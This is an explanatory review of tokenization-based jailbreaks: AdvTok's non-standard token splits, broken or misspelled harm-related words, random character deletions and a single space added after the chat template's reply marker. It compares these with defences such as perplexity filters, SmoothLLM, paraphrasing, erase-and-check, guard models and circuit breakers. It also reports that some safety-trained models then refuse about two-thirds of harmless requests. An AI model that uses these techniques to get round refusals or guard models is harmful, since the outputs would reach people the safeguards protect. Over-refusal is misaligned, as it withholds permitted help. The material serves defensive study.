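Language models train on one standard way of splitting text into tokens, but they can often read text split in other ways. Geh and colleagues asked small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 fifteen multiple-choice questions, each split at random in many ways. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one. Fifteen questions is a small test, but *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also found that chat models cope with unusual splits, and traced this ability to the clear boundary between the user's message and the reply in instruction training. Llama-3.1-8B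 can repeat oddly split words correctly, but it also takes them for misspellings. The boundary likely matters because a model that only continues text would carry on in the same garbled style, while a chat model has learned that its reply need not resemble the message.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this ability varies widely between languages, models and tasks.

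### Splits that avoid a refusal

Geh and colleagues argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly when text is split into tokens in the standard way, while the model also understands text split in many other ways. This would be a pure case of mismatched generalisation, because the attacker does not reword the request.

AdvTok starts from a random split of the request into tokens, tries similar splits, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its response agreeably. Like GCG, AdvTok aims to make such an opening likely, but it adds no suffix to the request. The attacker needs access to the model's output probabilities and must be able to send the model tokens instead of text.

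The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini gave the highest harm score, first with the standard tokenization and then with AdvTok's. The three sets contain 520, 100 and 45 requests.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.1% → 23.7% | 5.1% → 39.4% | 9.7% → 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.6% → 6.1% | 0.1% → 1.4% | 7.4% → 11.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.3% → 10.8% | 0.9% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 13.4% |

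These are averages over 32 replies per request, so they are lower than if a single harmful reply counted as a success. Scores from StrongREJECT, which rates each reply against the original request, were also higher with AdvTok in all nine cases.

AdvTok did better than GCG on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but worse on Gemma 2, where GCG's success rate on AdvBench was 20.1%. GCG ran for only 100 steps, a fifth of the original number. Adding AdvTok to AutoDAN's readable prompts raised the AdvBench success rate on OLMo 2 from 18.5% to 55.1%. On Llama 3, the combination did worse than AdvTok alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training may have included known jailbreaks, so that AutoDAN's text itself triggers a refusal.

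It is unclear how much the search contributes. For one request, Geh and colleagues also tried random splits, and many got more harmful replies than the standard split. They do not report this comparison for the full sets of requests.

Unusual splits can also mislead a guard model. Llama Guard, which uses the same tokeniser as Llama 3, classified 3.3% of AdvBench requests as safe with the standard split and 16.2% with AdvTok's. A guard model that receives plain text would split it in the standard way, so this weakness matters only if the guard receives the attacker's tokens directly.

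Most users of a commercial chat model can't use AdvTok because they can send only text, which the provider's tokeniser then splits. Someone running an open-weight model can send any tokens, but can also use simpler attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply. AdvTok therefore matters more as evidence about safety training than as a practical threat.

### From a broken word to a missing refusal

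An attacker who can send only text can still influence how it is split into tokens by changing the spelling. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) propose that a changed character makes the tokeniser break up a word that would normally trigger a refusal. In their account, the unfamiliar pieces weaken the refusal signal, which forms mainly in the last 30% of the model's layers, and the reply then begins with agreement.

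They measure the signal at the first token of the reply:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \max_{r \in R} z(r) - \max_{a \in A} z(a)$$

Here $z$ is the model's score for a token, $R$ contains typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $A$ contains agreeable ones, such as "Sure". Suppose the toy model scores "Sorry" at 9 and "Sure" at 4 when asked about a cake. The gap is 5, so a refusal is more likely. If breaking up the word "cake" changes the scores to 5 and 6, the gap becomes −1.

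Li, Wu and Liu searched for places to insert spaces inside words in 50 HarmBench requests. The gap turned negative in 209 of the 238 cases where it had been positive. The rate was 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, 84% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 86% for Qwen-3-4B, 92% for Mistral-7B and 100% for Gemma-3-4B. Broken words can therefore remove the signal, but these rates don't measure how often ordinary typing errors would, because the search was designed to lower the gap.

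A negative gap often did not lead to a harmful reply. A judge model assessed the replies in 167 of these cases, from every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, using only the first 300 characters of each reply. Li, Wu and Liu describe 48% of these replies as genuinely harmful, but only 18% fulfilled the request, while the other 30% addressed it partially, with significant caveats.

Some of these requests might have succeeded without being altered. Mistral-7B had the highest share of full or partial successes, 65%, and its gap was positive for all 50 original requests. But in a separate test it complied with 48 of 100 unaltered requests, so a positive gap does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

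Other experiments give better evidence that it matters which words are broken. Li, Wu and Liu tried about 520,000 single-letter changes on four models. Every change altered the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point, and the sensitive positions were mostly in harm-related words. On Qwen-3-4B, Unicode changes that added tokens without splitting those words had less than half the effect of inserted spaces.

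They also altered one word per attempt, with up to 200 attempts per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, 40.9% of requests got past a refusal-phrase check when the altered word was related to the harm, compared with 13.3% when it was neutral. Altering a harm-related word worked better on all six models tested by this measure, but on only four of them when a model judged whether the replies were harmful.

One possible reason is that breaking up a word can obscure the request for the model as well as bypass its safety training. When Li, Wu and Liu asked five models what 20 broken-up words referred to, the models recovered between 30% and 60% of them. The rest of a sentence would often help, but the model may still miss the intent of a prompt that a person reads easily.

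To explain why safety training misses altered words, Li, Wu and Liu scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) and found no deliberately broken-up prompts. In tests, their detector recognised nearly all prompts with odd capitals or with digits in place of letters, and all those with ten inserted spaces, but only 30% of those with three inserted spaces, so the datasets could contain a few lightly altered prompts. The datasets are also only a rough guide to the private data companies use to train their models.

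### Random changes without a search

An attacker may not need to know which words matter. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 randomly altered versions of each of 450 harmful requests and sent them all to the target, without using its replies to guide later attempts. Some versions had a random string added, and others had about 5% of their characters replaced, inserted or deleted. For the toy model, a deletion might give "How do I bke a cake?"

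The main tests covered 17 open-weight models, five of which are in the table. In a separate test on GPT-4o, random deletion raised the success rate from 34.9% to 44.2%. In the table's first three columns of figures, the model always picks its most probable next token, so repeating the original request would give the same reply. In the last two columns, the model samples its tokens, and the original request also gets 25 attempts.

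| Target model | Original, once | 25 random suffixes | 25 random deletions | Original, 25 samples | 25 random deletions, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.1% | 18.9% | 29.8% | 23.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.6% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 38.7% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Phi-3-Small | 16.7% | 22.9% | 38.0% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 88.6% |

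Deletions worked much better than suffixes on the four models other than Mistral. Vega and colleagues suggest that changes inside the request disturb its tokens more than a string added at the end does. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the later finding that splitting a harmful word matters more than adding tokens around it.

The last two columns provide a control that most jailbreak studies lack. Repeating the original request produced much of the same gain, and deletions added almost nothing beyond that on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The comparison is slightly unfair to deletions, because a request with deletions needed at least two successful replies out of 25 to count, while the original needed only one. Vega and colleagues chose these thresholds using human labels for 1,220 sets of replies, to limit the judge's false alarms. If one success is enough for both, deletions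 lead by 3 to 19 percentage points.

The judge compared each reply with the original request, so it could reject answers to a different question. Vega and colleagues also ran PAIR, which succeeded far more often on most models, but they noted that its prompts tend to soften the request. In one example, PAIR turned a request for an insult into a request for tactful criticism, and the judge still passed the reply.

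### A single added character

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found by accident that one extra space could make a model answer harmful requests. They added the space after the chat template's marker for the start of the reply, so the user's request did not change. They tested 100 AdvBench requests and checked the replies for refusal phrases. This check was right for 74 of the 80 replies they reviewed by hand.

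| Target model | Nothing added | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Adding a space did not make Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 more compliant, but other single characters raised the attack success rate from 0% to as much as 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to as much as 58% for GPT-3.5. Characters other than a space more often led to gibberish, which the refusal-phrase check would count as a success.

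The proposed explanation is that tokenisers usually join a space to the word that follows in English text, so a single space is rarely a token of its own. Lin, Brown and colleagues tokenised 10,000 samples of web text and found that, for five of six tokenisers, at least 96% of single-space tokens came before a number. A model given such a token may therefore start a numbered list instead of a refusal. Adding the space raised the share of Vicuna-7B's replies that began with a number from 0% to 82%. The explanation does not cover every model, since the first Llama began its replies with a space whether or not one had been added, yet the attack's success rate against it rose from 1% to 92%.

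This attack depends on the weakness in the first few tokens that Qi and colleagues described. It also requires control over the text after the user's message, which many chat services do not allow. But developers could accidentally weaken a model's safety training if their software fills in a chat template slightly wrong.

### Restoring the standard text or training on variety

The simplest remedy for unusual splits is to convert the incoming tokens back to text and split it again in the standard way. Geh and colleagues caution that this can lose information when several tokens spell the same text. The model would still receive a standard split, so the loss is a drawback for legitimate users but doesn't let attackers bypass the defence. Accepting only text also ensures a standard split. Neither measure protects an open-weight model whose user controls the software, so Geh and colleagues suggest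 making safety part of the main training, which they did not test.

Splitting the text again does not help when the spelling has changed. Li, Wu and Liu tried normalising prompts, or restoring ordinary spelling before the model reads them. This restored the refusal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, for odd capitals and digits in place of letters. It restored none on four of the five models for spaces inserted within words, though some of these results rest on very few cases. Vega and colleagues propose correcting typing errors, which might catch random deletions, but they did not test this.

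Another approach is to train the model on many splits of the same text, so that it relies less on any one of them. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly varying the splits during training substantially improves robustness to unusual splits and to attacks that exploit them. Training against one specific change may not generalise as well. After Lin, Brown and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions with an extra space before each reply, attacks that added this space succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces. Attacks that added other single characters still worked.

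Li, Wu and Liu tested whether adding broken-up prompts to safety training would fix the problem. They altered half the harmful prompts in the training data and trained models either to copy refusals or to prefer a refusal over a harmful reply. They then attacked each model with up to 200 random alterations per request, and also counted how often it refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

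| Model | Attack success: before | Copying refusals | Preferring refusals | Harmless requests refused: before | Copying refusals | Preferring refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 35.5% | 7.2% | 66.8% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 11.2% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 66.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
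| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 32.4% | 3.6% |

Training models to copy refusals greatly reduced attack success on Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. The paper counts Mistral as a success too, although its attack success rate fell by only 4.5 points. Training models to prefer refusals barely affected harmless requests but gave no reliable protection. In four repeat runs on a smaller set of examples, Mistral's attack success rate ranged from 20% to 37%, and its apparent improvement disappeared in one of them.

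Li, Wu and Liu conclude that broken-up prompts are a necessary part of the training data but not enough by themselves, though their experiment does not establish that the prompts are necessary. Llama refused just as many harmless requests, 67.6%, after being trained to copy refusals of intact prompts, so much of the damage came from the training method. Li, Wu and Liu also adjusted only a small set of added weights, and adjusting more of the model might work better.

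Harmless examples with the same kind of noise might help a model tell odd spelling from harmful intent. Vega and colleagues recommend this after testing a version of Zephyr that its developers had trained to resist GCG suffixes. That model had also become more likely to refuse harmless requests followed by random characters.

A model that reasons in writing before it replies can also restore the altered words itself. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3-4B gave harmful replies to 1.5% of 200 altered requests, down from 5.5%, and often wrote out the intact word before refusing. Li, Wu and Liu also instructed two models without built-in reasoning to analyse each request first. On 50 altered requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, while Llama's fell from 70% to 64%.

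## Which defences detect or stop each kind of change

Most of the success rates so far come from models protected only by their own safety training. A provider can also reject prompts that look unlike ordinary text, alter prompts before the model answers them, screen prompts or replies with a guard model, or train the model further to resist attacks. Each defence relies on attacks having some property, and GCG's suffixes have more of these properties than substituted words do.

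An attack on a filtered model succeeds only if the prompt passes the filter and the model then gives a harmful reply. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, therefore distinguishes the share of attack prompts that pass the filter from the share that also obtain a harmful reply. Most published tests give only the second figure. The survey also measures a defence's false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake) and the delay and memory it adds.

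### How a perplexity filter finds gibberish

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. For example, a 20-token request with a loss (negative log-probability) of 3 per token has a perplexity of $e^3$, or about 20. If an attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens with a loss of 9 each, the average loss rises to 6 and the perplexity to about 403.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. The Simple Adaptive Attack puts about 25 optimised tokens after a readable template of about 500 tokens. If the template's tokens have a loss of 2 and the optimised tokens a loss of 9, the average loss is 2.33 and the perplexity is about 10, half that of the plain request in the first example.

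Mura and colleagues therefore designed a filter that slides a window of $W$ tokens along the prompt, one token at a time, and uses the highest perplexity it finds. With $\ell_t$ as the loss of token $t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W = \max_{t} \, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} \ell_{t+i}\Big)$$

With a window of ten tokens, the gibberish in both examples scores $e^9$, or 8,103.

Substituted words change perplexity far less. If an unusual synonym raises the loss of two adjacent tokens in the original request from 3 to 6, the average perplexity rises from 20 to 27, and the highest window perplexity is 37. A threshold low enough to catch that would probably reject many ordinary prompts too.

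### Word substitution against perplexity filters

Mura and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts from three public collections exceeded it. Because that is only three prompts, the true false-positive rate on similar text could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. It could be higher for text unlike those collections, such as computer code.

The filter was tested in three versions. The main version used the sliding window and a separate scoring model, a hardened version of Llama-3-8B. The other two used the target model for scoring, one with the average and one with the sliding window. The table shows the success rates on two targets.

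| Target and attack | No filter | Window, separate model | Average, target model | Window, target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 94.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Mistral-7B, LatentBreak | 75.5% | 71.1% | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-7B, unmodified request | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
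| Gemma-7B, AutoDAN | 32.7% | 0.0% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-7B, LatentBreak | 59.8% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 58.5% |

The main filter stopped every successful GCG prompt on all 13 models in the study, but it lowered the success rate of LatentBreak's word substitutions by between 0.6 and 8.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that short, fluent substitutions can get past a filter that reliably catches gibberish.

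LatentBreak's prompts do not get past every perplexity filter. When Gemma-7B scored the prompts by average perplexity, LatentBreak's success rate fell from 59.8% to zero. The substituted words cannot be the only reason, because the same filter also rejected the unmodified requests that had succeeded. The shortness of the prompts does not fully explain the result either, because the filter passed nearly all of the harmless prompts, and one of the harmless collections also consists largely of short instructions. Filtering by average perplexity also cut LatentBreak's success rate from 28.3% to 10.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 54.7% to 28.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.

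The choice of scoring model matters as much as the choice between average and window. The main filter, which used a separate model for scoring, rejected all of AutoDAN's long, readable prompts. On Mistral-7B, they all passed when the target model did the scoring, with or without the window. The separate model's developers had trained it to break off when it processes harmful content, so it may assign low probability to known jailbreak templates for reasons other than poor fluency.

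A window filter is also more likely to flag long prompts because it checks more windows. A 20-token prompt has 11 ten-token windows that could exceed the threshold, while a 200-token prompt has 191. Mura and colleagues found that the main filter cut PAIR's success on Vicuna-13B from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%, although both attacks write readable English. Their prompts were six to seven times as long as the original requests. Mura and colleagues attribute the drop to local spikes in wordy prompts, which is consistent with this effect of length. Part of LatentBreak's advantage may therefore come from adding so few tokens.

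PiF did worse than LatentBreak under perplexity filtering. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to reject prompts with a perplexity above 400, PiF's success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat fell from 100% to 69.4%. The drop is consistent with PiF often producing clumsy sentences. Lin and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the threshold, so the drop is not directly comparable with LatentBreak's.

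### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits a different weakness of optimised suffixes. A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, so changing a few characters usually breaks it. When the researchers randomly changed 10% of the characters in each suffix, the attack's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% for some types of change.

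SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge sorts the replies into refusals and answers. If more than half are answers, the user receives one of them, and otherwise a refusal. A harmless question with a few typing errors usually still gets answers, so the vote should let it through.

If each altered copy independently leads to a safe reply with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the vote is safe is

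$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If each of five copies has probability $\alpha = 0.8$ of producing a safe reply, the chances of three, four and five safe replies are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is safe with probability 0.94. But voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If $\alpha$ is only 0.4, the chance of a safe majority is 0.32, which is lower than the 0.4 for a single copy.

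The guarantee Robey and colleagues prove therefore depends on $\alpha$ being high. They obtain it by assuming that the attack sits in a suffix and fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. If $k$ is 5, the attack fails on most copies.

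With ten altered copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies, with scattered characters replaced, reduced it from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. A version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary one.

Word substitution does not necessarily meet the condition behind the guarantee. Suppose the toy model refuses to explain how to bake a cake but answers "How do I prepare a cake?" The prompt has no suffix to disrupt, and the model can still interpret "How do I prepqre a cake?" Most of the perturbed copies may then get an answer, in which case the vote passes one of those answers to the user. The theorem does not imply that word substitutions are fragile, though some might be, especially where refusal depends on a single verb.

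PiF succeeded on 95.6% of requests under SmoothLLM, compared with 100% without it. The 95.6% figure may overstate the attack's success because Lin and colleagues checked only for refusal phrases. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts sometimes led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, which several common judges count as a successful jailbreak.

Readable rewrites such as PAIR's fall between suffixes and single-word changes. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In PiF's tests on Llama-2-13B-Chat, however, PAIR's success rate fell only from 56.2% to 55.4%.

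### Rewriting the prompt before the model answers

A provider can also have a language model paraphrase each prompt. This tends to remove a GCG suffix, because the suffix is gibberish with no meaning to preserve. For example, "How do I bake a cake? lantern violin" might become "What is the method for baking a cake?", which the toy model refuses.

The effect on a substituted word could go either way. A paraphrase of "How do I prepare a cake?" might happen to bring back "bake" and trigger the refusal, or it might introduce yet another wording that the model never learned to refuse. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts, and PiF still succeeded on 81.6% of requests. The table shows the results of all four of their defence tests, on Llama-2-13B-Chat:

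| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PiF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 56.2% | 100.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.0% | 53.2% | 69.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 1.4% | 55.4% | 95.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 1.2% | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.6% | 51.1% | 11.2% |

When Lin and colleagues adapted PiF to three of the defences, its success rate rose to 87.1% under the perplexity filter, 100% under paraphrasing and 60.7% under Llama Guard 3. The GCG column doesn't show how well the defences work, because the suffixes came from a smaller model and almost never worked on this target even without a defence.

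Semantic smoothing combines paraphrasing with SmoothLLM's vote. It makes several altered copies of the prompt by correcting its spelling, changing verb tenses, replacing words with synonyms, or translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting it. In one version, a small neural network chooses the operation for each prompt.

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose DR-Smoothing, which randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of the rewriting operations so that the model receives ordinary text again. They compared it with earlier defences on AdvBench and also measured how well the defended model followed harmless instructions. For semantic smoothing and DR-Smoothing, the table gives results for the version in which a network chooses the operation.

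| Defence | GCG on Vicuna | PAIR on Vicuna | Instructions followed, Vicuna | PAIR on GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% | 56% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 37.7% | 42% | 62.5% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 19.3% | 8% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% | 34% | 44.0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 35.4% | 24% | 58.7% |
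| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 36.7% | 12% | 61.2% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna followed, which is a large loss for stopping attacks that a perplexity filter stops with almost none. Rewriting the prompt preserved far more of the model's ability to follow harmless instructions. Some of the success of the last two defences may come from training, because the network is trained on both jailbreak and harmless prompts. When DR-Smoothing's operations were chosen at random, PAIR succeeded on 36% of requests to Vicuna and the share of instructions followed fell to 30.5%.

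None of these tests included word substitution, but Lin, Niu and colleagues found that changing characters worked better against GCG, while changing words worked better against PAIR. Word-level noise might therefore also work better against substituted words, since it could remove the word the attack depends on.

### Guarantees and the conditions they need

Several defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee covers only attacks that meet its conditions. The suffix version of erase-and-check deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each version. If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so erase-and-check detects the attack at least as often as the filter detects plain harmful requests.

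The theorem gives a strong guarantee against suffixes of limited length but none against substitution, because deleting words cannot restore the ones that were replaced. For example, no deletion turns "How do I prepare a cake?" into "How do I bake a cake?" The filter may still recognise the new wording as harmful, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

DR-Smoothing's guarantee applies to any defence that votes over altered copies. For the vote to end in a refusal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it is enough that each copy leads to a refusal with probability

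$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

With ten copies and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. Lin, Niu and colleagues call the bound tight, but a direct calculation with the binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough. The theorem assumes a value for $\alpha$, so a provider would have to measure how often a model refuses altered copies of a prompt for each kind of attack, including word substitution.

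For classification, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee aimed at word substitution. It calculates how many words of a text someone could replace without changing a language model's label for it. The method first shortens the text to its most informative words, then makes many variants, each keeping a random selection of words and replacing the others with synonyms. It discards variants whose meaning seems too different from the rest and takes a majority vote over the labels of those that remain.

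The guarantee comes from counting. If a text has $n$ words, each variant keeps $s$ of them and an attacker has changed $d$ words, the chance that a variant keeps at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

A defence can label a ten-word text "harmful" or "harmless" by majority vote over variants that each keep two of its words. If the attacker changes two words, 38% of the variants contain at least one changed word, and if the attacker changes three, 53% do. If 90% of the original text's variants are labelled "harmful", changing two words leaves at least 52% with that label, even if every affected variant switches to "harmless", so the majority label stays the same. Changing three words could leave as little as 37%, so the guarantee covers at most two changed words.

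CluCERT relaxes this worst case by multiplying $\Delta$ by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the labels remain after the replacements. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 gives larger guaranteed numbers, but they are only as sound as the evidence for that value.

With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average number of replaceable words was 1.58 for film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for maths problems. A jailbreak can change many more words than this, since LatentBreak and MIST may replace any number of words in a request. Wang, Jin and colleagues mention jailbreak defence in their summary, but they report results only for classification and maths.

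A guarantee of this kind also produces false positives, because it covers every replacement, including those that change the meaning. If a guard model's "harmful" label for "How do I bake a cake?" is certain to survive any one-word change, the guard will also label the harmless question "How do I cut a cake?" as harmful. The more word changes the guarantee covers, the more such false positives the guard must produce.

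### An audit with fluent prompts

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested such defences when their conditions fail. It used six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, including role play, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases. It did not test word-substitution attacks by name, but its prompts, like those attacks, are fluent and have no suffix to remove.

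Four of the six models refused every prompt when no defence was added. The table gives the average success rate across all six models and the rates for the two that sometimes complied.

| Defence | Average | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
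| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

No defence lowered the attack's average success rate by more than 2.7 points. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 trials at any of five thresholds. The researchers who first proposed a perplexity filter found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, but warned that the method does not work on prompts written by people. The success rate was the same whether erase-and-check deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which suggests that the attack did not depend on any part of the prompt's ending.

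Self-denoised smoothing is a defence that uses infilling. It hides 30% of a prompt's tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. The method was meant to remove odd tokens, but the visible 70% of a fluent prompt usually indicates what belongs in the gaps, so the model tends to rebuild the request. It should also tend to rebuild a request with substituted words. If "prepare" is hidden in "How do I prepare a cake?", the model might fill in "bake", but it might equally choose "make".

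Small differences in the table are unreliable. A perplexity filter and erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5% under the filter and DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check. If the models received the original prompts in both cases, chance or some difference between runs must have caused these increases. The audit presents the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 as harm caused by SmoothLLM, with a p-value of about 0.03, but one or two results that strong would be expected by chance among 30 comparisons.

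The differences between models are much larger and more consistent. For single-message prompts, choosing a model that refuses reliably helped more than adding any of the five defences to a model that does not.

### Guard models for prompts and replies

A guard model classifies a text by its content, so fluent wording helps an attack evade it less than it helps against a perplexity filter. Of the four defences that Lin and colleagues tested against PiF, Llama Guard 3 was by far the most effective, reducing the attack's success rate from 100% to 11.2%. PiF leaves most of the request unchanged, including many of the words that express the attack intent, and the guard can detect those words even if the target model does not refuse.

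This suggests a trade-off for word substitution in general. A guard model can more easily recognise a prompt that keeps the original intent plain. Attackers can avoid this by making the request vaguer or more innocent, but the reply is then less likely to provide what they wanted. The published results for LatentBreak don't include a guard-model test, which would be useful because the attack's intent judge checks every substitution.

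PAIR's success rate fell only five points under the same guard, from 56.2% to 51.1%. A pretext may hide harmful intent better than substituted words do, but PAIR is also known to soften requests, so the guard may have been right to pass many of its prompts. The target's replies to PAIR had an average harm score of only 1.52 out of 5, so many of them avoided the refusal phrases without containing much harm.

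Screening replies avoids the problem of disguised prompts, because a successful attack must end in a harmful reply however the attacker words the request. Wang, Ji and colleagues list several systems that can screen both prompts and replies, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and Constitutional Classifiers.

Researchers often judge whether an attack succeeded with the same kind of classifier that a provider could use to block harmful replies. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used Llama Guard 3 to count CCJA's successes. Every success was therefore a reply that Llama Guard 3 classed as harmful, and a provider who ran the same classifier on the replies would have blocked them all.

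An attacker who knew about the classifier could still keep trying until a harmful reply got past it, and the published rates do not measure how many harmless replies it would block in ordinary use. Some judges also use information that a provider would lack. For example, the HarmBench classifier, which was used to count LatentBreak's successes, compares the reply with the original request, but a provider would see only the reworded one.

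### Models trained to resist attacks

Developers can also build resistance into the model. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) trains a model to refuse harmful prompts that an attack keeps regenerating during the training. Circuit breakers take another approach, linking the internal states that accompany harmful content to a mechanism that interrupts the reply. Mura and colleagues tested LatentBreak and other white-box attacks on three hardened models, without a perplexity filter:

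| Model | Unmodified request | GCG | Simple Adaptive Attack | AutoDAN | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% |

Hardening nearly eliminated the attacks that add suffixes or long templates. It also weakened word substitution considerably. LatentBreak's success rate fell from 28.3% to 5.7% (nine of 159 requests) on Llama-3-8B, and it also fell from 75.5% on Mistral-7B. LatentBreak had white-box access to the hardened models, which few attackers would have.

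LatentBreak is the only white-box attack with more than negligible success on these models. Mura and colleagues make that claim about all methods, but on R2D2, PAIR succeeded on 57.2% of requests and TAP on 78.6%, both far more than LatentBreak. R2D2's training had evidently taught it to resist strings like GCG's, but not to refuse the same requests in other words. Adding the main perplexity filter reduced PAIR to 20.7% and TAP to 18.8%, about the same as LatentBreak's 20.8%, so each defence stops some attacks that the other misses.

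Some of the ordinary paraphrases that Lüdke and colleagues tried also got past circuit breakers.

### False positives and running costs

A filter with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the requests it rejects. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of those but also rejects 0.5% of the harmless requests. It rejects 900 attacks and 4,995 harmless requests, so about 85% of its rejections are wrong. A provider can lower this share by sending suspicious prompts to a second, more careful check instead of refusing them.

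In an extreme example from the audit, one defence monitored conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four messages. It raised an alarm slightly less often in conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak (12.1%) than in those that did not (15.1%).

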